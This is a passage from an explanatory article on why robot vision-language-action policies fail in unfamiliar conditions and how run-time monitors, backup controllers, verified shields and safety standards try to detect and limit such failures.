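But language still affects policies to some extent. When Chen and colleagues added a single distracting clause to the original instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 0.5% of runs, while most of the other policies succeeded in over 60%. An instruction may therefore have little influence until it looks unfamiliar, when its effect can be large. In the Colosseum V2 tests, π0.5's success also fell further as the instruction departed from the one it had learned, and it fell most with random English words.

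### Memorized positions and camera angles

A policy that has memorized a motion should repeat it even when the motion no longer makes sense. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the robot still reached for the spot where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the robot picked up the soup. These are individual examples, but the failures with moved objects are also consistent with memorization. In LIBERO-Plus too, several policies performed only slightly worse when the researchers added distracting objects, but much worse when they moved the target.

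Memorization may also explain why policies fail at combined tasks. One policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, each as a separate task, but it consistently failed when Zhou and colleagues asked for both in one instruction. If it were carrying out two independent skills that each work 90% of the time, it should have completed both in about 81% of runs.

Moving the camera can make a policy fail. Suppose a policy has learned to move the gripper 20 centimetres to the left when a mug appears at a certain place in the image. If someone turns the camera, the mug appears elsewhere in the image even though it hasn't moved, and the policy sends the gripper to the wrong spot. A camera on the robot's wrist should help, because it moves with the gripper and shows where the mug is relative to it.

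Fei and colleagues compared two versions of the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT, one with only an outside camera and one with a wrist camera as well. When they moved the outside camera, the version with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of runs and the version without one in 16.8%. When they blacked out the outside camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

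How a policy expresses its movements can make this problem worse. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) points out that many policies give movements in directions fixed to the room, so the same task, such as approaching a handle, requires different numbers when the starting pose changes. The paper's policy instead uses its observations to choose the directions in which it expresses movements. Its largest gains came with moved cameras and new starting poses, as expected from this explanation, but it still failed in about a third of those runs.

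### Small errors that add up

A robot has more chances to fail in a longer task. If a task has 20 stages and the robot completes each one 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 82% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because a small error can put the robot in a position that none of its training demonstrations contain, where a larger error is more likely. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, call compounding error a classic source of failure in long tasks for robots that learn by imitation.

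Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of error matters. When they added random errors to every movement command, π0.5's success rate fell only from 73% at the mildest level to 68.5% at the strongest. When they delayed its commands, the success rate fell from 72.5% with a one-step delay to 35% with a five-step delay. New camera images probably let the policy correct random errors before they build up, whereas a delayed command is based on a situation that has already changed.

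Soh and Lim also describe a cause of failure that more data or parameters cannot fully remove. Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or the right. Many VLAs turn random noise into a movement, and a small change in the noise produces only a small change in the movement. If some noise values send the robot left and others send it right, the values in between must produce movements in between, and some of those send the robot into the island.

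A neural network policy that turns noise into movements may sometimes go left and sometimes go right. If no safe movements connect the two routes, the policy provably has a non-zero chance of choosing an impossible movement. The chance may be tiny, and engineers can avoid it by making the policy always go left or by adding a separate switch that chooses a side before the noise comes in.

### Are larger policies sturdier?

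The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how well these policies handle changed conditions. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT both have about 7 billion parameters, but with a moved camera, OpenVLA succeeds in 1.1% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 59.7%. π0 and π0.5 each have about 3 billion, but from a new starting pose, π0 succeeds in 6.6% of runs and π0.5 in 79.6%. The policies in each pair were trained differently, and OpenVLA-OFT also has the wrist camera.

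In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) aimed to show that a small policy could also be robust. Their model, which has 0.9 billion parameters, receives the last eight images from each of two cameras and writes a short plan and a description of the current stage before the robot moves. It learned to write these from examples generated by a model with 35 billion parameters.

CoTinyVLA succeeded in 86.3% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks. The best of the larger policies compared, the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT+, succeeded in 79.6%. CoTinyVLA led in all four task sets, by 2.8 to 15.9 percentage points.

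CoTinyVLA differed from most of the larger policies in training as well as size. It had trained on LIBERO-Plus's own training data, while most of them had learned only from ordinary LIBERO scenes, so *StellaVLA* (2026) describes the published results as zero-shot. OpenVLA-OFT+ is a fairer comparison because it had also trained on altered scenes, which raised its success rate about ten points above that of OpenVLA-OFT, a policy of the same size. In Higham and colleagues' runs, π0.5 almost matched CoTinyVLA, reaching about 85% after fine-tuning on ordinary LIBERO scenes alone.

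Lee and colleagues also retrained CoTinyVLA without some of its parts, keeping its size nearly the same. Without reworded instructions in the training data, its success rate on the Spatial tasks with new wording fell from 86.9% to 74.6%, while the other kinds of change affected it about as much as before. With one image per camera instead of eight, its success rate with new starting poses fell by 16 percentage points. The training data and the input therefore affected different weaknesses.

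CoTinyVLA still fails often under some changed conditions. On the Spatial tasks, its success rate falls from 94.4% with the mildest changes of starting pose to 7.1% with the strongest. On the Long tasks with new wording, it succeeds 68.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for OpenVLA-OFT+. Lee and colleagues attribute this gap partly to CoTinyVLA's small backbone, so a larger network may help with long tasks described in unfamiliar language. They trained the full model only once, so another random seed might give somewhat different results.

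None of these four benchmarks isolates the effect of size, which would require training small and large versions of one policy on the same data and then testing them under changed conditions. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary LIBERO tasks, where SmolVLA's success rate rises with size, but by less each time: 82.8% with 0.24 billion parameters, 87.3% with 0.45 billion and 88.8% with 2.25 billion.

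*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes differences in robustness to how a policy uses its vision-language model rather than to the model itself. The paper's policy first breaks an instruction into simple steps, so new wording never reaches the part that moves the arm. The policy ranked fourth of 14 on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark but succeeded in only 9.8% of runs where the camera had been moved.

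### Homes the robot has not seen

Tests in real rooms provide the best evidence that varied data helps. In the 2025 paper on π0.5, Physical Intelligence trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes, from 3 to 104, and tested them in other homes. Performance generally improved with more homes. With 104, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. The network stayed the same size, so size can't explain the improvement.

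Data from other sources also helped. Most of π0.5's early training examples came from other robots, other tasks and the web, and versions trained without some of this data did worse. In Figure's 30-home trials, learning from human behaviour first also raised the success rate. The π0.5 result is encouraging for robots entering new homes, but it is an average over chores such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed.

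A large network may be necessary to make use of so much varied data. The results in Colosseum V2 fit this idea. π0.5 lost fewer points than ACT to visual changes, and its image-processing network is larger, with about 400 million parameters compared with ACT's 11 million or so. But π0.5's image-processing network had also learned from a large collection of web data, while ACT had no earlier training, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of data either.

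### Two failures on the road

Accidents can happen when a machine operates in conditions its developers did not plan for, but the neural network is not always at fault. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation report in 2019.

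The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

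Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but the company had programmed it to delay any emergency response for one second to avoid false alarms. By then the car could no longer avoid the collision, and the software was designed in such cases to slow the car only gradually and sound a warning.

The board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also criticized Uber's weak safety procedures. The wavering classification is the kind of error that a neural network can make in an unusual situation. But engineers wrote the rules that discarded positions and delayed the response, and a reviewer could have found those faults by reading the design. The crash shows that the ordinary software around a network can make the network's errors much worse, but it is poor evidence that a network's size makes a vehicle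 dangerous.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis had trouble because this unusual situation occurred in many places at once. They stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and the cars waited for answers.

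This account comes from the company, not from an independent investigation. If it is right, the networks did not misread the lights, and the bottleneck was a procedure that had worked when the fleet was smaller. Testing one car at one dark light, even thousands of times, would not have revealed the problem. The 3/*n* limit assumes that trials are independent, but the power cut affected hundreds of cars that all relied on the same group of people.

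## Detecting unfamiliar situations and restricting the robot's actions

Engineers use proofs and tests to try to establish in advance what a robot will do. They can also accept that some of its behaviour will surprise them, and try to detect problems early and limit the harm. A run-time monitor checks the robot as it operates and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. A shield replaces any proposed action that would break a stated safety rule. Both programs must work in homes where the robot has never been tested, although they don't have to predict what it will do there.

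### Distance from the training data

One kind of monitor checks whether the current input resembles the policy's training data. Comparing pixels works badly because a slight turn of the camera changes almost all of them. Most monitors therefore compare the network's activations. Engineers run the policy on its training data and record the activations of one layer for each input. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The monitor raises an alarm if the point for the current input lies far from the recorded points.

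The shape of the cloud matters. Suppose a layer has two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they nearly always rise and fall together (their correlation is 0.9). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean, but only the first resembles the training data. The Mahalanobis distance *D* takes this into account:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the new point, *μ* is the mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary and how closely they vary together. The distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2).

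In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to the last layer of two vision-language-action models. Flow matching starts from random noise, which also affects the activations, so they used the same noise for every measurement. They combined the distance with a check on whether the robot's successive plans agree. These policies plan more steps than they carry out, so each new plan overlaps with the previous one. If one plan leads to the left of a cup and the next to the right, the policy may be failing. A single change of plan is normal, so the monitor averages the differences over time.

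The two signals caught different failures in six tasks on real robots. On a task with blocks, the plan check scored 0.95 for π0.5 and the distance scored 0.73, where 1 means catching every failure without false alarms. On a task with a drawer, the distance scored 0.90 for the other model and the plan check scored 0.83. When either signal could raise the alarm, the scores were 0.81 on the blocks task and 0.91 on the drawer task.

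An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to failure. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) trained a detector to tell ordinary LIBERO scenes from ones with a moved camera, new lighting or other changes. It flagged 84.6% of the altered scenes and 6.2% of the ordinary ones, but OpenVLA still succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 altered runs. A robot that stopped whenever its surroundings looked unfamiliar would therefore abandon many tasks it could have completed.

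The detector had also learned from examples of the same seven kinds of change it was tested on, an advantage it would lack in a new home. Even so, it caught only 61% of rearranged layouts, although it caught every case of a moved camera.

### Disagreement among several networks

Engineers can also train an ensemble, which is several copies of a network trained with different random seeds, and compare the copies' outputs. Suppose the extra ReLU has strength *c* = 0.2 in one copy of the braking network and *c* = 0.9 in another. At 80 metres, the first outputs 0.2 and the second 0.9, a sign that the training data did not determine the answer.

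Agreement between the copies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can all be wrong in the same way. Weight decay would shrink *c* towards zero in every copy, so the copies would agree at 80 metres even though no example had covered that distance. If every copy of a pedestrian detector has learned to detect people by their orange shirts, they will all miss a person in a grey coat. Mahato and Ren (2026) also note in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* that uncertainty estimates can become less reliable when the data change, which is when they matter most for a monitor.

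Ensembles of large policies need a lot of computation, since five copies of π0.7 would have about 25 billion parameters. Drawing several movements from one policy and measuring how much they differ takes less computation. But Seligmann and colleagues found that methods drawing 32 movements at a time were too slow to use while the robot was working. The movements can also differ harmlessly, as when some pass a kitchen island on the left and others on the right.

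Mahato and Ren tried another low-compute method with OpenVLA. They made small random changes to the camera image and measured how much the policy's actions varied. This measure was no better than chance at identifying the steps shortly before a failure.

### Detectors trained on activations

A detector can also learn to recognize from the policy's activations that a task is going wrong. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to estimate how much of a task remains. They needed only successful runs, in which they labelled each moment with the fraction of time left, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, 40% should remain after 12 seconds. If the probe estimates 90% at that point, the robot is far behind schedule and the monitor raises an alarm.

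They tested this on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of which failed. The table shows how many failures each monitor caught when it raised false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE-LSTM | 37% | 72% | 53% of the run |
| SAFE-MLP | 8% | 77% | 75% of the run |
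| Robometer, fine-tuned | 34% | 72% | 56% of the run |

The two versions of SAFE, an earlier detector, also read activations but learn from both successful and failed runs. Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters, estimates progress from video. It takes about half a second per estimate, while the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The best of these monitors missed almost a quarter of the failures.

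The probe also worked on a real arm, but its performance varied by task. Its score for distinguishing good moments from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.87 for stacking blocks and 0.26 for pouring coffee beans without spilling. When the researchers trained it only on other tasks, its score for the coffee beans rose to 0.84. Each task had only 20 runs, so the scores for individual tasks are probably unreliable.

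A correct alarm can come too late for the robot to recover. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how long a run could still be saved by storing a simulation's state at regular steps and restarting it many times from each one. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs. Only 14 of those failures had a saved state from which continuing would probably have worked, and the last such state typically came at step 44 of 220. A scripted recovery, in which the arm lets go, backs off and tries again, could probably have rescued 33 of the 66, and the last chance to start it typically came at step 64.

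One monitor in this study raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for a while. It detected 88% of the failures, but its first alarm came at step 133 on average. By then, most of these runs could no longer be rescued by either method.

### How a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms

Half of the runs in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated test failed. With 300 failures and 300 successes, the progress probe would raise 192 correct alarms and 15 false ones, so 93% of its alarms would be real. Now suppose the same monitor watches a robot that fails at only one task in 100. Over 10,000 tasks, it would meet:

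- 100 failures, of which it catches 64% and raises 64 correct alarms
- 9,900 successes, of which it interrupts 5% and raises 495 false alarms

Only 64 of the 559 alarms, or 11%, are real. The monitor is no worse than before, but there are now far more successful runs in which it can be wrong. In general, if a share *p* of runs fail, and the monitor raises an alarm in a share *d* of failures and a share *f* of successes, then

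share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show operators how far they can trust an alarm. In one setting, its monitor catches at least 35% of failures before they happen and raises false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs. Because about 58% of the runs failed, at least 71% of the alarms are real. For a robot that fails 1% of the time, that guaranteed minimum would fall to under 2%.

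False alarms also build up because a monitor checks the robot many times in each run. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a run with 100 checks would have a 63% chance of at least one. Real checks are not independent, but the effect is still large. At step 60 alone, Zhu and colleagues' failure predictor wrongly flagged 12.5% of the runs that later succeeded, but by that step it had flagged 50.7% of those successful runs at least once.

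Acting on alarms is worthwhile only if stopping failing runs early saves more than false alarms waste. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that the robot stops at each alarm and that someone then resets the scene so it can start again. They counted a reset as equal to ten typical successful runs. Stopping a failing run at step 133 instead of 220 then saves the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wastes about 1.2. The monitor would be worth using only if its false alarm rate were below 1%, but the rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in less than about 3% of successful runs.

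These figures come from simulated failures in which the robot only ran out of time. If a failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be worth accepting.

### When the monitor meets something new

A learned monitor has the same weakness as the policy it monitors, because its training data do not cover every situation either. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a SAFE-style monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On tasks that were not in its training data, the false-alarm rate was 26.5%.

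Podolinsky and colleagues found a similar change when their monitor went from familiar tasks to new ones. They used a standard method to set the alarm threshold, aiming for false alarms in 20% of successful runs. The actual rate was 19.2% on familiar tasks and 37.2% on new ones. The monitor caught 72.9% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 61.8% on new ones. On a real arm performing a new task, it scored 25.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing scores about 20.

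Mahato and Ren covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle and trained a probe to recognize the steps before a failure. The probe ranked such a step above an ordinary one 97% of the time. When they shifted the image instead, this fell to 69%. The 97% also overstates how well the probe works, because they trained and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions.

A distance monitor that reads activations can also fail when the network produces the same activations for an unfamiliar scene as for a familiar one. In the two-unit layer that stores three features, a mug, a closed gripper and a nearby person together produce the activations (0, 0), the same as an empty scene. If empty scenes are common in the training data, (0, 0) lies in the middle of a familiar cluster and the monitor doesn't flag the scene.

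Podolinsky and colleagues partly address the problem with a stricter method for setting the threshold. The method searches for a threshold that meets targets for both missed failures and false alarms, and reports when it can't find one. For most of the targets they tried, it failed to find one in 4 to 7 of 14 cases. The thresholds it did find always met both targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, they met the false-alarm target in only 40% to 86% of cases, because the method's guarantee, like other conformal guarantees, assumes that new runs resemble the old ones.

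Another remedy, described in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), is a monitor that keeps learning from whether each run succeeded. In a typical example, a real robot running π0 switched to stacking blocks without warning. Over the next 30 runs, the updated monitor ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one in 85.0% of pairs, compared with 75.5% for a monitor that had stopped learning. The updated monitor had no advantage until results came in, so it can't be relied on to catch the first failure in a new home.

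### Networks that score proposed actions

Some researchers use the word "verifier" for a learned model that scores a robot's proposed actions. The model estimates which action is most likely to work but doesn't prove anything, unlike verifiers that check a network against a specification.

Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, built an action verifier for π0.5. They recorded 100 runs of each task and trained a small network to predict whether the run would succeed, based on the images, the robot's recent history and a proposed movement. At each decision, π0.5 proposes two movements and the robot carries out the one the network scores higher.

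In four simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate from 78.8% to 82.3%. Choosing between the two movements at random gave 77.5%, so the improvement came from the scores. On three real tasks, success rose from 44.7% to 67.3%. GPT-6 Astra did no better as the judge and took about seven seconds per decision instead of 0.7.

These gains are useful, but the robot always carries out one of the two proposals, even if both would knock over a glass. The score is itself a learned prediction. The researchers trained a separate network for each task, and these results don't show how reliable the scores are on a task that none of the networks had learned.

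### Backup controllers and filters

A shield only has to prevent certain actions, not determine whether the robot will succeed. Engineers can often write down a rule for preventing those actions and prove that it works.

In the Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller operates the system only while a simple backup could still take over safely. Suppose a neural network drives a wheeled robot towards a wall at up to 1 metre per second. The backup applies the brakes, slowing the robot by 1 metre per second every second, so the robot needs half a metre to stop from full speed. A switching program checks the distance to the wall ten times a second. Since the robot can travel 10 centimetres between checks, the program must switch to the backup as soon as the wall is less than 60 centimetres away.

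The proof that the robot won't hit the wall then involves only the brakes, the top speed and the switching rule, so it holds regardless of the neural network's size or outputs.

A barrier-function filter intervenes more gently. Let *d* be the distance to the wall and *u* the distance that the network proposes to move towards it in the next step. The filter could require

*u* ≤ 0.5*d*

If the wall is 40 centimetres away and the network proposes to move 30, the filter allows 20, half the distance. In the next step it allows at most 10, then 5, so the robot can approach the wall but never reaches it. The filter leaves a proposed movement unchanged if it is within the limit, and otherwise picks the closest permitted one. A barrier certificate shows that one particular controller is safe, while a filter imposes a similar condition on any controller.

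This simple filter works only for a robot that can stop instantly. With the brakes described above, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would hit a wall 40 centimetres away whatever the filter did. For a robot that needs distance to stop, the rule must take speed into account so that the filter slows the robot down in time.

Both methods depend on sensors and on a model of how the robot moves. If spilled water halves the braking force, the robot needs a metre to stop, so handing over to the backup at 60 centimetres is too late. If the distance sensor can't detect a glass door, neither the backup nor the filter will intervene.

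### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually a good response to an unfamiliar situation for a slow robot on wheels, but it can be dangerous for other robots. A robot arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped. A humanoid that freezes in mid-step can fall over, possibly onto a child. Before stopping, it may have to finish the step, put down what it is carrying and reach a stable position. This requires a working balance controller, and in Figure's robots that controller is itself a neural network.

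A car that stops in a fast lane can be hit from behind. A safer backup system might drive it to the side of the road, but to do this the car must steer and see the traffic, and a faulty camera may have triggered the alarm. The right response can also depend on what other machines are doing, as when Waymo's waiting cars blocked traffic during the San Francisco power cut.

Engineers therefore need to verify both the backup and the decision to use it. Simple backups are the easiest to verify, but the robots that are hardest to stop safely tend to need complicated ones.

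### A small network that chooses the action

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a system that splits the robot's policy into a large network and one small enough to verify. The large network, called the Controller, processes the camera image and the instruction and summarizes them as 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. The small network, called the Safety module, has two layers of 32 units. It receives the context along with readings from a few simple sensors and chooses the action.

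In one version, the robot drives across a room to a place named in the instruction. It can turn left, turn right or drive forward. The large model is based on SmolVLA and has about 256 million parameters, while the Safety module has about 2,000. The module's sensor readings are 11 distances from a laser scanner that covers the half-circle in front of the robot.

Engineers write the safety rules in terms of the sensor readings. Under one rule, the robot must not turn left or drive forward if the three leftmost distances are all 20 centimetres or less. The module must satisfy this rule for every possible context, so the rule applies even when the large model misidentifies a wall as a doorway.

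Before the robot is used, a program called ε-ProVe divides the module's possible inputs into boxes and searches for boxes in which the module obeys all the rules. These boxes make up the certified region. The robot carries out the module's action unchanged if the input falls in this region. Otherwise, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. The table shows the results in simulation, where the shield prevented every violation.

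| Task | Certified share of inputs | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a dot in a 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

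A large certified region limits where the shield can interfere, but how often it interferes depends on where the robot spends its time. The indoor robot with the custom model had the smallest certified region, yet its shield replaced only about one action in 800.

Replacing even a few actions can make the robot succeed less often. With SmolVLA, the shield replaced about one action in 90, and the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. A replacement only has to be safe, so it may take the robot away from its goal, for example when the robot turns away from a wall.

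Corsi and colleagues also tested the system on a real Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. They used a version that navigates without an overhead image, and did not retrain it. ε-ProVe had certified 77.1% of this version's inputs. Over 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. The shield helped, although 18 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%. The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, far more often than in simulation.

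ε-ProVe tests random points, so its certificate is statistical and weaker than the proofs that verifiers such as α,β-CROWN provide. In the simulated tasks, the aim was 99.99% confidence that the module breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified region. For the real robot, the confidence was 97.6%. The module could also break rules more often than the share of the region suggests, if the robot often encounters the inputs where it fails.

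The rules have gaps. The rule about the three leftmost distances, read literally, does not apply if a chair leg shortens only one of them. The real robot also treats a missing reading as a clear distance of 3 metres, so an obstacle that the scanner can't detect counts as open space. Each rule covers only the robot's next action, so it doesn't rule out a collision with someone who walks into the robot's path.

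The larger limitation is that the rules can cover only what the simple sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example that a glass should not stand near the edge of a table, a situation a laser scanner can't recognize. In the thirty-first home, a system like FEARL could keep the robot from driving into the bed but not from dragging the toy along with the duvet.

### What standards and law require

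Safety standards generally don't require a mathematical proof of everything a neural network will do, so manufacturers can instead make a safety case, a structured argument that the whole system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For a robot, the evidence might include test results, a proof about the shield and records of past faults. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on the safety case.

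The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. It sets requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. A manufacturer can build these outside the neural network, so that they work regardless of the network's output. This approach works better for a robot arm bolted to the floor than for a humanoid that may fall when it stops. ISO has therefore been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. It was still a draft in 2025.

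In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in cars. Manufacturers who follow it must set safety requirements for the AI parts, show that the training and test data are suitable, and support their conclusions with a safety argument.

Under 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on machine learning in aircraft, developers have to define the conditions in which a network will operate and show that their data cover them. If they can't explain the network well enough, they should reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring the network and switching to a backup.

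The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" if they perform a safety function. It is debatable whether this includes a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. A manufacturer might avoid the question by using conventional software for the safety functions.

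The regulation also prohibits such systems from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A shield with reliable position sensors can keep a robot within its movement space. Limiting the robot to its defined task is harder if it is a household robot that accepts any spoken request, because someone would first have to write down which actions belong to the task.
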